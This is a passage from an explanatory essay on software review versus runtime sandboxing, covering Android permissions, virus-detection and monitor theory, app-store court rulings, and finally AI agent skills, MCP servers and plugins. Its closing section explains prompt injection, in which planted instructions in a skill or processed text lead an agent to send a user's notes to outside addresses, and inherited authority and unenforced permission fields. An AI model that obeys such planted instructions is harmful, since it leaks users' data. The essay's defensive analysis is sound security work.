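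Google responded in Android 13, released in 2022, with a feature called restricted settings. If an app comes from outside a store, Android may block the user from turning on accessibility access until she opens a separate page and allows it. The extra step gives a hesitant user time to think, and it probably prevents some thefts. But someone who trusts the app may follow its instructions through that step too, and the feature does not cover malicious apps that get into a store. It is unclear how many infections the feature has prevented, but it didn't end the problem. Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* still described accessibility abuse as a key threat in March 2026.

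Android 17 goes further for people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode. The mode removes accessibility access from every app not labelled as an accessibility tool (Google, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*, 2026). It also blocks apps from unknown sources (ThaiCERT, *Android 17 Enhances Security by Restricting Accessibility API Access*, 2026), which should make it harder for malware to gain accessibility access just by claiming the label.

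This is a much stronger limit, because the user can't make an exception for one app. But she can still turn off the whole mode, and a scammer could try to persuade her to do so. Most people will probably never turn it on. The mode also restricts honest apps that use accessibility access for other purposes, presumably including the one in the 2021 study.

Google has also limited what some permissions allow. Android now hides one-time login codes from most apps for three hours, even apps the user has allowed to read texts. By then the code will usually have expired. This protects people who gave a harmful app access to their texts months ago and have forgotten about it.

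### Access through the user's own act

Often the phone doesn't need to show a prompt. In a picker like Android's file picker, choosing a photo gives the app access to it, and the user doesn't have to predict what the app would do with the rest of her library. In 2012, Felt and colleagues pointed to designs like this as a possible way to avoid prompts that people ignore.

Android 14 let users share only selected photos with an app, and Android 17 extends the idea to contacts and location. To connect a user with one friend, an app used to request the user's whole address book. With the new contact picker, the user chooses the friend, and the app gets temporary access to only the details it requested. The user can also tap a location button to share her precise location for a single task, such as finding a nearby café, while the app is open.

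If an app can get a user's location only when she taps a button, it can't track her while the phone is in her pocket. She also doesn't see the same prompt repeatedly, so she is less likely to stop paying attention to it.

But developers may prefer to keep requesting broad access, which is less work and gives them more data. Google says it will use Google Play's policies to encourage many apps to adopt the new designs, though those policies don't cover apps installed from other sources.

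These designs can't stop a scammer from persuading a user to pick a photo of her recovery phrase. Some apps also need access that a single tap can't provide. For example, a running app has to track its user's location for an hour with the screen off.

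## Which harms can each method stop in principle?

Better engineering could have prevented some of the failures described so far, such as Google not comparing the code of browser extensions, but others have deeper causes. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have proved several results about what checks and limits could achieve even with unlimited skill and money.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

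Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. He then proved that no program can always decide correctly whether another program is a virus.

The proof starts by assuming that somebody has written a perfect virus detector. An attacker could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus". The program therefore infects nothing if the detector calls it a virus, and is a virus if the detector says it isn't. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

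Detecting viruses by watching what programs do has the same problem as detecting them by reading code. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into runnable programs. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, but it may do so only when it receives particular inputs. To predict whether it will, a detector has to analyse those inputs, which are themselves programs, so it faces the same problem again.

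The theorem shows that every detector is wrong about some program, but not that it is wrong often. A store can still choose which mistakes to make. If it rejects every program it cannot show to be harmless, including the self-contradicting one, no virus will get in, but it might also reject many harmless programs. This policy is practical only if the store can tolerate those false alarms, and package registries, where most releases are harmless, can tolerate very few.

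A platform can reduce this problem by making developers write programs that are easier to analyse. Manifest V3 does this to some extent by requiring an extension's code to be in the package that Google reviews.

Cohen wrote that no scheme can detect every virus, although any particular virus can be detected by some scheme. He suggested accepting both false positives and false negatives to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise argues for aiming at solutions that work well in practice.

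The theorem is also about infection, which is not the same as harm. One of Cohen's examples is a virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses her files to save space. The fake Ledger Live app was harmful but infected nothing, so even a perfect virus detector would have passed it. It was harmful because thieves had published it under another company's name, which no analysis of the code alone could have established.

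### What a monitor can enforce

Runtime enforcement has different limits. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied execution monitors, which follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls are execution monitors, as are the checks an operating system makes when a program tries to open a file.

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. Before the first read it allows everything, and afterwards it allows everything except sending. Under this rule, the note-taking tool could contact its server before it read the password file but not after.

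He proved that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- Each run of the program either obeys the rule or breaks it, whatever the program might do in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can put that right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

In other words, a breach must show at a definite step of a single run. Rules like this are known as safety properties.

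A rule that everyone who requests a printer must eventually get it fails the third condition. However long someone has waited, the printer might still become free, so the monitor can never tell that the program has broken the rule. The monitor could enforce a deadline of 1,000 program steps by stopping the program before the thousandth step. It couldn't enforce a deadline of ten seconds this way, because time would keep passing after the program stopped.

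Rules about information flow matter more for third-party tools, but they fail the first condition. Suppose a tool's messages must reveal nothing about the user's password, and the tool sends the number 8. The message reveals nothing if the tool sends 8 to everyone, but it reveals something if the tool sends the length of each user's password. The monitor can't tell these cases apart by watching this one run, because they differ only in what the tool would have sent if the password had been longer.

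A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that forbids all messages after the tool has read the password. This would prevent this leak, but it would also stop an honest tool from syncing the user's notes. Sandboxes mostly avoid the problem by not letting the tool read the password. That doesn't work when the tool needs the data, which is why a phone could not stop SparkCat from misusing photos once the user had granted access.

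Even an enforceable rule works only if the monitor covers every way of breaking it. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. Reardon and colleagues caught an app reading locations from photos, a route that Android's location permission did not cover.

### Analysing, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with two methods that act before a program runs. Static analysis accepts or rejects the program. Program rewriting changes the program so that it can't break the rule, but leaves the behaviour of programs that already obey the rule essentially the same. For some of the paper's example rules, the table shows which methods can enforce each rule exactly, for every possible program.

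| Rule | Static analysis | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finishes within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| There is at least one input on which the program finishes | no | no | no |

An analyser can check whether a program obeys the 100-step rule by trying every input that the program could read in that time. But no analyser can decide, for every program, whether it will ever write to the boot sector, which holds the code that starts the computer. A monitor can block the write when the program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict it.

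The secret-file rule restricts information flow. A monitor might try to enforce it by running two copies of the program, one with the file and one without, and comparing their behavior. But the copies can behave equivalently overall without matching step by step, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely to determine whether they differ. A rewriter can change the program so that any list of files it requests omits the secret one, without having to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file.

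The last rule would do little for security, but it shows that rewriting has limits too. Rewriting also requires trust in the tool that makes the changes.

In theory, a monitor can enforce any rule that static analysis can, because it could run the same analysis when the program starts. But this assumes that both have the same information, so it doesn't make admission review unnecessary. Hamlen and colleagues note that if the analyser has the source code and the monitor has only the compiled program, each may be able to enforce rules that the other can't. A store also has information that a phone lacks, such as what else the developer has published. And static analysis finds a problem before the program runs, whereas a monitor may find it partway through a task that somebody then has to undo.

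A monitor can also detect a breach too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends an item to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program signals that it has finished, so the service lends the item to another program, and then the first one uses it again. The monitor can detect this, but by then two programs are using the item at the same time.

### The gap between check and use

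A similar problem arises whenever something can change between being checked and being used. In an operating system, the gap may last a fraction of a second. A program may correctly determine that a file name refers to a harmless file, but if another program then makes the name refer to a different file, the first program will open a file it hasn't checked.

A tool can turn harmful years after a marketplace approves it. The browser extension Clean Master worked normally for about five years before its owners sent out a malicious update. Permissions have the same weakness, since an app may use one long after the user has forgotten granting it.

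Checking more often shortens the gap between check and use. Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation checks every access to a file, and stores recheck tools when they review updates and rescan existing listings. Ensuring that the thing checked is the thing used is more reliable. An operating system can open a file, check the opened file, and give the program that file instead of a name to look up again. Pinning a tool to its reviewed version does the same, but doesn't cover content the tool fetches later. For permissions, the nearest equivalent is access that expires when the task ends.

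### Honest programs that misuse their authority

Some harm occurs even though every program is honest and every check works as designed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the company had given it permission to write there. According to EPFL, the Swiss technical university, the same folder held the company's billing records, and when one user named the billing file as the place for the debugging information, the compiler overwrote the bills.

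The user had no permission to change the billing file. But the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, and the compiler was allowed to write to the file. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, point out that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system. When it wrote to the file, nothing showed which of them it was acting for.

Admission review could miss this because the compiler contained no malicious code. A careful reviewer might have noticed the design flaw, but only by considering how the compiler's permissions could combine with the user's choice of file. A monitor that enforced the company's rules would have allowed the write.

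Hardy concluded that computers needed capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object, such as a file, that also carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would give the compiler access to a debugging file instead of just the file's name. She could not give the compiler access to the billing file, because she had no access to that file herself. Miller and Shapiro's preferred way of copying files works on the same principle, because the program receives files that the system has already opened.

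Cohen's experiments show that a program can take over a system by using the authority of the people who run it. In 1983 he released a virus on a Unix system, with the administrators' permission and without exploiting any programming errors. When someone ran an infected program, the virus ran too, with all of that person's access. In each of five attacks, the virus gained full control of the system in under an hour, and the average was under 30 minutes.

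### Why the two success rates don't simply combine

Review and runtime enforcement miss different harms, so using both should stop more harm than using either alone. How much more depends on how often they fail on the same tools.

Suppose attackers submit 1,000 malicious tools. Review stops 95% of them, leaving 50, and runtime limits stop 70% of those from doing harm, leaving 15. The general formula is

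*harmful tools remaining = N × (1 − r) × (1 − e)*

where *N* is the number submitted, *r* is the share that review stops, and *e* is the share of the survivors that runtime limits stop.

The value of *e* applies only to the harmful tools that pass review, so testing the sandbox on all 1,000 can give the wrong figure. Suppose the sandbox stops 700 of the 1,000 and the platform concludes that *e* is 70%. Many of those 700 may be crude programs that try to open other programs' files, and review may catch nearly all of these as well. The 50 tools that pass review might mostly act within the access that users grant them, as the fake Ledger Live app did. If the sandbox stops only 20% of these 50, 40 harmful tools remain, rather than the 15 that a 70% rate would leave.

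To get from 40 back down to 15 by improving review alone, the store would have to stop about 98.1% of the submissions instead of 95%, assuming the limits still stopped 20% of the rest.

Attackers make this kind of overlap likely. An attacker who knows a tool must get through both review and a sandbox will probably look for a fraud that needs no unusual access, since that makes it easier to get past both.

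But review can also raise *e* by refusing permissions that tools don't need. If the limits then stopped 90% of the remaining 50, only five would be left.

All these figures are invented, and they count tools rather than victims. The real value of *e* is hard to measure because a platform would need a good sample of the malware its own review missed.

### Programs that come with a proof

With both methods, the platform has to either find out whether a tool is safe or contain it in case it isn't. A third approach, proof-carrying code, makes the developer prove that the tool is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed it for code that runs inside an operating system's kernel. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the developer submits a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. If the kernel finds the proof valid, it can run the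 program without monitoring it for breaches.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) presents a general way to run programs from untrusted sources. The computer running the program can quickly check the proof that comes with it, without cryptography or help from anyone else, so users don't have to trust the marketplace's review. This also narrows the gap between check and use, since the computer can check the proof against the exact code it is about to run.

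Cohen's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the computer only has to check whether one particular proof is correct, which is much easier than deciding whether every possible program is safe. It rejects any program without a valid proof, including safe programs whose developers couldn't produce one.

For a long time, the main obstacle was writing the proofs. Schneider notes that people at first had to write them by hand, though compilers could later generate them for certain rules. Proving properties of ordinary software took experts years, which was impractical for most projects.

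AI has greatly reduced the effort of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a verification company. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), Claude wrote a billion lines in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs.

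People can trust those billion lines without reading them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points that developers use for fuzz testing, feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for all inputs under 64 megabytes. They apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

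Most real-world programs run on other processors, such as the x86 family. Later in October, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof of how an entire x86 Linux program behaves from start to finish. Like Anthropic's proof, it is about the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler has errors. This would matter in a case like XcodeGhost, where the malicious code wasn't in the developers' source code.

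However, a proof establishes only the property chosen for it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right rule and modelling the system correctly. For example, a library could satisfy a rule against crashing and still copy the user's passwords to a server. Proofs of this kind mainly protect people from flaws in software that isn't meant to do harm.

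Developers could also try to prove that a tool obeys rules against malicious behaviour. A sandbox can already enforce some of these rules, such as never opening files outside one folder. Proofs could add more for rules about information flow, because a proof can cover all of a program's possible runs at once, which a monitor cannot. For example, a developer might prove that nothing the note-taking tool sends depends on the user's passwords.

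Fraud would still be hard to rule out. The fake Ledger Live app's developers could have proved that it sent recovery phrases only to their own server, because that was where they wanted the phrases to go.

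## Where both methods have been tried, which did more of the work?

No large platform has published how much harm its review prevents and how much its runtime limits prevent. The next best evidence comes from comparing ecosystems that rely on the two methods to different degrees. The ratings in this table are rough, and the last column gives an example of harm that got past both methods.

| Ecosystem | Review before installation | Limits while running | Harm that got through |
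|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone App Store | strong: software and a person check every app | strong | SparkCat, which stole recovery phrases from photos |
| Google Play | medium: software checks every app, people check suspicious ones | strong | SparkCat |
| Android without Google Play | fairly strict in some stores, none for many web downloads | strong | banking trojans that misuse accessibility access |
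| Mac App Store | strong | strong | the fake Ledger Live app |
| macOS outside the store | weak: an automated scan, which users can bypass | weak: the sandbox is optional | adware posing as a software update |
| Snap Store | weak: mostly automated | strong for most apps | fake cryptocurrency wallets |
| npm | very weak | very weak | worms that stole publishing keys |

No row combines strong review with weak limits, so the table can't show what review achieves alone. Traditional Linux distributions come closest, because their maintainers choose and package the software they offer, and much of it then runs with all the user's authority. The XZ Utils back door still got into development versions of several distributions.

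### Why malware counts can't be compared

Counting the malware in each ecosystem does not show which one protects people best. An attacker can publish hundreds of npm packages automatically in a day, while a fake iPhone app has to get past a reviewer, so the counts partly reflect how easy it is to attempt an attack. Researchers also count different things, such as package versions, apps or infected phones, and they search some places more thoroughly than others. In 2021 Apple had tools for collecting malware data on Macs but not on iPhones, according to *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2021), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

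Counts also give equal weight to very different kinds of harm. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, found that 18.3% of 12 million Android devices had encountered at least one unwanted app over four months. An earlier study had found malware or other unwanted software on 15% of a large company's Windows computers, also over four months. Kotzias and colleagues concluded that Android, despite its sandbox and official store, did not seem to be doing better than Windows.

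But their definition of "unwanted" includes apps that only show aggressive adverts, and it doesn't depend on how much an app can do once installed. Android's sandbox could therefore prevent a great deal of harm without changing the 18.3%.

### The same sandbox, different sources

Android allows a more useful comparison, because an app runs in much the same sandbox wherever it came from. Kotzias and colleagues used records from a security company's customers, covering June to September 2019. These records often included the name of the program that had installed each app. The researchers classified an app file as unwanted if at least four of the antivirus scanners on VirusTotal flagged it. Two of the three researchers worked for NortonLifeLock, which sells security software.

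| What installed the app | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Share of its app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Package installers, which open an app file already on the phone | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

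App files from other stores were about five times as likely to be unwanted as those from Google Play. That figure counts each file once, no matter how many people installed it. Dividing each source's share of unwanted installations by its share of all installations shows that an installation from another store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play.

The same calculation gives package installers a risk nearly 20 times that of Google Play. People probably installed most of these apps by hand, and the records don't show where the files came from. Some people may also have wanted an app that the scanners flagged.

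The share of unwanted files varied widely among the other stores. It was 0.7% in Amazon's store and 0.9% in the phone maker Vivo's, close to Google Play's 0.6%, but 10.5% in the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% in Huawei's.

Review probably explains much of the difference between stores, though perhaps not all. People who use other stores may want different apps, such as pirated games, which attackers like to imitate. But attackers have good reason to prefer Google Play, where they can reach the most people, and its rate was still among the lowest. The researchers had scan results for only 13% of app files and counted the rest as harmless, so they regard their estimate of affected phones as a minimum.

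Google Play was also the source of two-thirds of the unwanted installations, because people get most of their apps there. The study can't show how much harm the sandbox prevented, because the sandbox was much the same for every source and the study measured only how often unwanted apps reached people's phones.

Google reports that in 2025 its Play Protect scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside its store. Google also blocked 266 million risky attempts to install 872,000 different apps. It blocks an installation when the app comes from a source such as a browser or messaging app and requests permissions that fraudsters often misuse.

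The figures show that harmful apps outside Google Play are a large problem, but not how much riskier apps from outside the store are than those in it. Google does not say how many harmless apps people installed from the same sources, or how many of the blocked apps were harmless. The 27 million can't be compared with the 1.75 million apps Google kept out of its store that year, since not all of those were malicious. Google also has an interest in the matter, since it earns money from its store and is introducing developer verification for apps from elsewhere.

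Still, Google would have little reason to block these installations if it thought the sandbox was enough. The blocked apps would have run in the sandbox too, but users could have granted them the access they needed to commit fraud.

### Little review, with and without a sandbox

The Snap Store offers apps for Ubuntu and other versions of Linux. Most of them run in a sandbox, and for years Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, relied mainly on automated checks before listing them. In February 2024 a user reported losing nine bitcoin, then worth about $490,000, after typing his recovery phrase into a fake version of a wallet app called Exodus.

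As with the fake Ledger Live app, the thieves needed no unusual access, so the sandbox had not failed. Canonical responded the following month by having people review the names of new apps for impersonation before developers could use them.

Npm also had little review, but its packages normally run without a sandbox, so the Shai-Hulud worm could steal developers' login details without anyone typing them into a fake window. The Snap Store's usual sandbox normally prevents an app from reading login details saved by other programs, so it would be much harder for a worm to spread there.

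The comparison is imperfect because programmers' publishing keys make npm an unusually good place for a worm. But the types of harm are consistent with the difference in runtime limits. Attackers can steal without asking when programs have unrestricted access. A sandbox forces them to ask the user, and many people refuse or never open the app.

Runtime limits therefore seem to provide most of the protection against programs that try to take data without the user's help. Review is the better defence against programs that trick the user into handing data over, which runtime limits do little to stop. Which method prevents more harm overall depends on how often attackers would attempt each kind of attack if neither method existed, which nobody knows.

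### Malware that Apple notarized

Apple scans Mac apps from outside its store before they can run without a warning. This process, called notarization, is automated and much less thorough than App Store review. In August 2020, researchers found that Apple had notarized Shlayer, malware that posed as an Adobe Flash Player update and installed adware. Apple withdrew its approval, but within days the attackers were distributing newly notarized versions.

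Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified that 110 instances of malware got past Apple's protections on the Mac in 2020. Like the app stores' yearly totals, this count doesn't give a miss rate.

Notarization still lets Apple revoke an app's approval and close the developer's account once it learns that the app is harmful. This limits how long a known harmful app can spread, although Shlayer's makers evidently found it easy to start again.

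These failures also don't show how well a more careful review would have worked. The US District Court for the Northern District of California made this point when Apple cited Mac malware as a reason not to open up the iPhone. The judge reasoned that if notarization was less secure, that showed the limits of malware scanning, and Apple could add human review.

### Mickens and Rubin on the iPhone

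Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020, partly over the rule that people could get iPhone apps only from the App Store. Apple defended the rule on security grounds, so the court had to consider how much app review adds to the protection the iPhone already provides.

James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who testified for Epic, said that the operating system largely guarantees the iPhone's safety and that review adds little. When the judge asked whether the sandbox would still work on apps that reached the phone without Apple's involvement, he said it would (Courthouse News, *Apple Overstates Security Benefits of App Store Business Model, Expert Testifies*). He also compared the iPhone with the Mac, which Apple advertises as very secure even though Mac users can install apps nobody has reviewed.

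The comparison with the Mac is weaker than it looks, because many Mac apps run with neither review nor a sandbox. If Macs really are as safe as iPhones, the sandbox may not matter much either. Mickens's stronger argument was that the sandbox works the same way whoever distributes the app.

Aviel Rubin, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, testified for Apple. He argued that it is unwise to let people download malicious apps and then rely on denying those apps permissions. He also worried that decentralised distribution would leave users only as safe as the least careful store.

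Much of the disagreement was about what "security" means. For Mickens, it meant preventing an app from acting without authorisation or exposing sensitive data. Rubin also included cases in which the user might agree to the harm, such as a children's app that asks for a home address, or a noughts and crosses game that asks for camera access. Mickens had not considered scams, and he acknowledged that including them might change his opinion of human review.

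### What the American judge found

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers identified four protections against malware on the iPhone: scanning for known malware, requiring registered developers to sign their code, the sandbox, and the App Store's checks. She noted that only the last depends on how people get their apps. This supports Mickens, but the number of protections doesn't show how much harm each one prevents.

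She also found that his argument did not account for how often users grant permissions by mistake. Federighi gave the example of malware that poses as a dating app, asks for access to the user's photos, then encrypts them and demands a ransom. Epic did not explain how the operating system could prevent this.

Gonzalez Rogers found that human review plays "a meaningful role". A reviewer can check that an app matches its description and needs the access it requests. She concluded that distributing apps only through the App Store made iPhones more secure, mainly by protecting people from deception. This restriction also helped keep out fraud and offensive content and protect privacy. On privacy, Mickens agreed that a computer has no general way to tell whether the text someone types is private.

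The evidence behind these findings was thin in places. The judge cited a security company's claim that 98% of cyberattacks rely on deceiving people, a figure that covers much more than phone apps. She also called the error rate of app review relatively small, although Apple's former head of review had put it at around 15% in 2015. That rate would mean more than a million mistakes on Apple's 2025 submissions, though many might be wrongful rejections of harmless apps.

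The judge declined to decide whether Android was less secure than iOS. Android differed in other ways, including weaker sandboxing, that could explain a higher malware rate. The experts also disagreed about whether several stores would review apps better than one. Mickens thought more people would be looking for problems, while Rubin thought each store would learn less from past attacks. She found both effects plausible but had no evidence of which was larger.

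She did not accept that Apple had to be the only distributor to get the benefits of review. Apple could review an app and return it to the developer to offer elsewhere. Documents from the iPhone's early development showed that Apple had considered requiring signed apps while letting developers distribute them freely. But few disputed that letting people install anything from the web unchecked would increase infections, and even Mickens called that model "absolute mayhem".

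Epic lost most of the case because it had not proved that Apple was an illegal monopolist. The judge did not need to find that the App Store rule was necessary for security, and her reasoning suggests she would not have found that it was.

### The British and Australian rulings

Two courts returned to the question in 2025. In Britain, Rachael Kent brought a claim on behalf of about 36 million Apple customers over the App Store's rules and charges. Rubin again testified for Apple, and Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology testified for Kent. The tribunal found both experts somewhat argumentative and relied mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

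The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025) considered two alternatives to Apple's system. In one, rival stores would review the apps they sold. In the other, Apple would still vet every developer and review every app, but other stores could distribute the apps. Federighi agreed that the second was possible in principle.

Apple replied that review works less well when someone else sells the app. A developer could show Apple an accurate description of a simple password app, then advertise it to customers as an app from their bank. Apple would also lose some of the customer reviews, complaints and payment data that help it find harmful apps, and it might take longer to remove those apps.

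The tribunal accepted that Apple's control contributed to the iPhone's security and that opening up distribution might cause some of these problems. But it considered them marginal and thought Apple and other stores could agree to share data. It noted that the sandbox, other software protections and some form of review would remain without Apple's restrictions. It could not tell how much of the difference between iPhones and Android phones came from the restrictions, because Android had been slower to adopt measures such as developer verification.

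Apple's point about descriptions seems stronger than this suggests, since the fake wallets worked by being disguised as something else. Even so, before installing an app from any store, a phone could show the description that Apple had reviewed.

The tribunal concluded, partly on legal grounds, that the restrictions were neither necessary for security nor proportionate. It accepted that some people who used other stores might suffer harm, but held that a dominant company may not restrict competition to protect them.

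In Australia, Justice Jonathan Beach ruled largely for Epic in its cases against Apple and Google. He found that significant parts of the iPhone's security can work whichever store an app comes from, and Apple did not persuade him that opening up distribution would cause the serious harm it predicted, according to MLex's *Judgment released in Epic Games' Australian antitrust case against Apple* (2025). He accepted that central distribution might have security benefits but held that they did not outweigh the damage to competition.

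He also thought Google's warnings about apps from outside its store were out of proportion to the risk, though not unlawful. A Google security manager had agreed in court that the warning in its Chrome browser doesn't indicate how likely a particular app is to be malicious. *Why App Store security is no longer Apple's silver bullet* (Sinha, 2025) reports that Federighi conceded during the trial that no disaster had followed the European Union's requirement that Apple allow other stores, but said iPhone users there now had a compromised experience. Apple still notarizes apps from rival stores in the European Union, so the example doesn't show what happens without review.

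All three rulings were about whether Apple could insist on being the only distributor, not whether review is worth having. No judge found review useless, and none measured how many attacks it stopped.

In October 2026, Beach ordered Apple to allow rival stores and direct downloads in Australia from March 1, 2027, but let Apple keep security scanning and notarization for apps from outside the App Store (Tsai (2026), in *Australia*). Apple could still delay or overturn the order on appeal. If it takes effect, researchers will be able to compare apps that run in the same iPhone sandbox but come from stores with different review standards, much as Kotzias and colleagues did on Android. They would need iPhone malware data, which Apple wasn't collecting when its case against Epic went to trial in 2021.

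## What is different about tools that AI agents use?

The third-party tools that AI agents install resemble npm packages more than iPhone apps, because anyone can publish one and it often runs with all of its user's access. But they differ from packages in that part of each tool is text that a language model reads and acts on.

Agent tools come in three main forms. One is the skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Its main file might explain in plain English how to turn a meeting recording into good notes. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted them.

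An MCP server is a program that offers an agent functions, such as searching a calendar or sending an email, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024. A local server runs on the user's computer. A remote server runs on its provider's computers, and the agent contacts it over the internet. A plugin is a package that can contain skills, MCP servers or both.

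OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, introduced in 2023, were more restricted. They ran on their makers' servers, could perform only the actions listed in a manifest, and had to pass automated and human review. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

### One installation and one use

Suppose the note-taking tool is now a plugin for an agent on a user's laptop. It contains a skill for writing up meetings, a script that turns recordings into text, a local MCP server that searches her notes, and the address of a remote server that reads her work calendar.

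She installs the plugin with one command. From then on, whenever she starts the agent program, it puts the skill's name and description into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. This takes about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*. The model also needs a description of each function that the two servers offer.

When she asks the agent to write up this morning's meeting, the model compares her request with the descriptions and picks the skill. The program then loads the skill's full instructions into the context. These tell the agent to run the script, which runs as an ordinary program. Li and colleagues point out that the model sees the script's output but not its code. If the script also copied her saved passwords, the model would have no sign of it.

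Next, the agent asks the local server for the notes of the previous meeting and the remote server for the list of attendees. The script and the local server normally run under her account on the laptop, so they can open whatever she can, including files where other programs store login details. Lens, whose agent software accepts such plugins, warns users that "Installing a plugin is running its code."

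The remote server can't open files on her laptop, but it receives whatever the agent sends it, and it reads her calendar with the access she granted when she linked her account. Aleinikov (2026) reports in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* that 53% of 8,774 remote servers don't require a login. That is fine for a server that offers weather forecasts, but not for one that holds private data.

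### Harm in plain language

A skill can do harm without containing any malicious code. If its instructions tell the agent to send every set of notes to an outside address, the agent may do so with its ordinary email function. A scanner that looks for malicious code would find nothing. The nearest equivalent among apps is the fake Ledger Live, which worked by getting people to enter their secrets, whereas an agent following a malicious skill may already have access to them.

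A reviewer can't always tell from the text whether an instruction is malicious, either. "Upload the notes to this server" could be theft in one skill and a backup in another. To recognise a planted instruction, the reviewer has to know what the skill is supposed to do, and Li and colleagues argue that the skill's description, which is limited to 1,024 characters, is too vague to show that.

Other software avoids a similar problem by separating commands from data. A well-built website sends its database a fixed command and sends the name a visitor typed separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. A language model, however, receives the skill's instructions, the meeting transcript and any web page it reads as one body of text. A skill written without malicious intent can therefore also cause harm if somebody has planted instructions in the material it works on. This is called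 prompt injection, and OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises plugin developers to assume it will happen to them.

Attackers can depend less on written instructions than on code, because the model may refuse to follow them. Models also respond differently to the same harmful skill. This protects some users, but it makes a test run less informative, because a skill that fails to mislead the reviewer's model may still mislead the user's.

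### Inherited authority

Unlike an Android app, a skill usually has no user ID or permissions of its own. Its instructions become part of the agent's task, so the agent can use any of its capabilities to carry them out.

Li and colleagues write *A* for all the actions open to the agent and *D* for the actions a skill declares. When a user approves the skill, she thinks she is approving *D*, but her approval covers *A*, in this session and every later one. The difference, *A* \ *D*, is everything the skill can do that she had no reason to expect. For a note-taking skill on a laptop, this might include deleting files and running other programs.

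The size of *A* depends on the agent program. A skill runs in a sandbox when developers use it through Anthropic's online service. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same skill runs with the user's full access unless she turns on the agent's limits on files and network connections. Red Hat (2026) wrote that nothing in Claude Code plugins runs in a sandbox, which seems to describe the agent without those limits.

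A plugin's parts can also trigger one another. Red Hat describes how a skill may start a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin.

### Why the permission field may not bind

The header of a skill can include a field called "allowed-tools", which the Agent Skills specification defines as a list of functions that are "pre-approved to run". Although the field resembles the permission list in an Android app's manifest, the specification does not require agent programs to block unlisted functions. On a literal reading, the field may only spare the user some permission prompts.

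The specification also labels the field experimental and leaves support for it up to each agent program. Willison (2025) liked how short the specification was but found it "quite heavily under-specified", and quoted this field as an example.

Even Anthropic's own products treat the field differently. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code uses it to determine what a skill may do, while the Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it. A reviewer who tests a skill in Claude Code might therefore see it stay within limits that don't exist in an agent built with the SDK. A user of that agent who trusted the field would be worse off than one who didn't know about it, because they would wrongly believe the skill was restricted.

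### Instructions that change after review

Some skills tell the agent to read further instructions from a web page each time it uses the skill. A developer may have a good reason for this, such as keeping up with a service that changes often. But whoever controls the page can change what the agent does without editing the skill.

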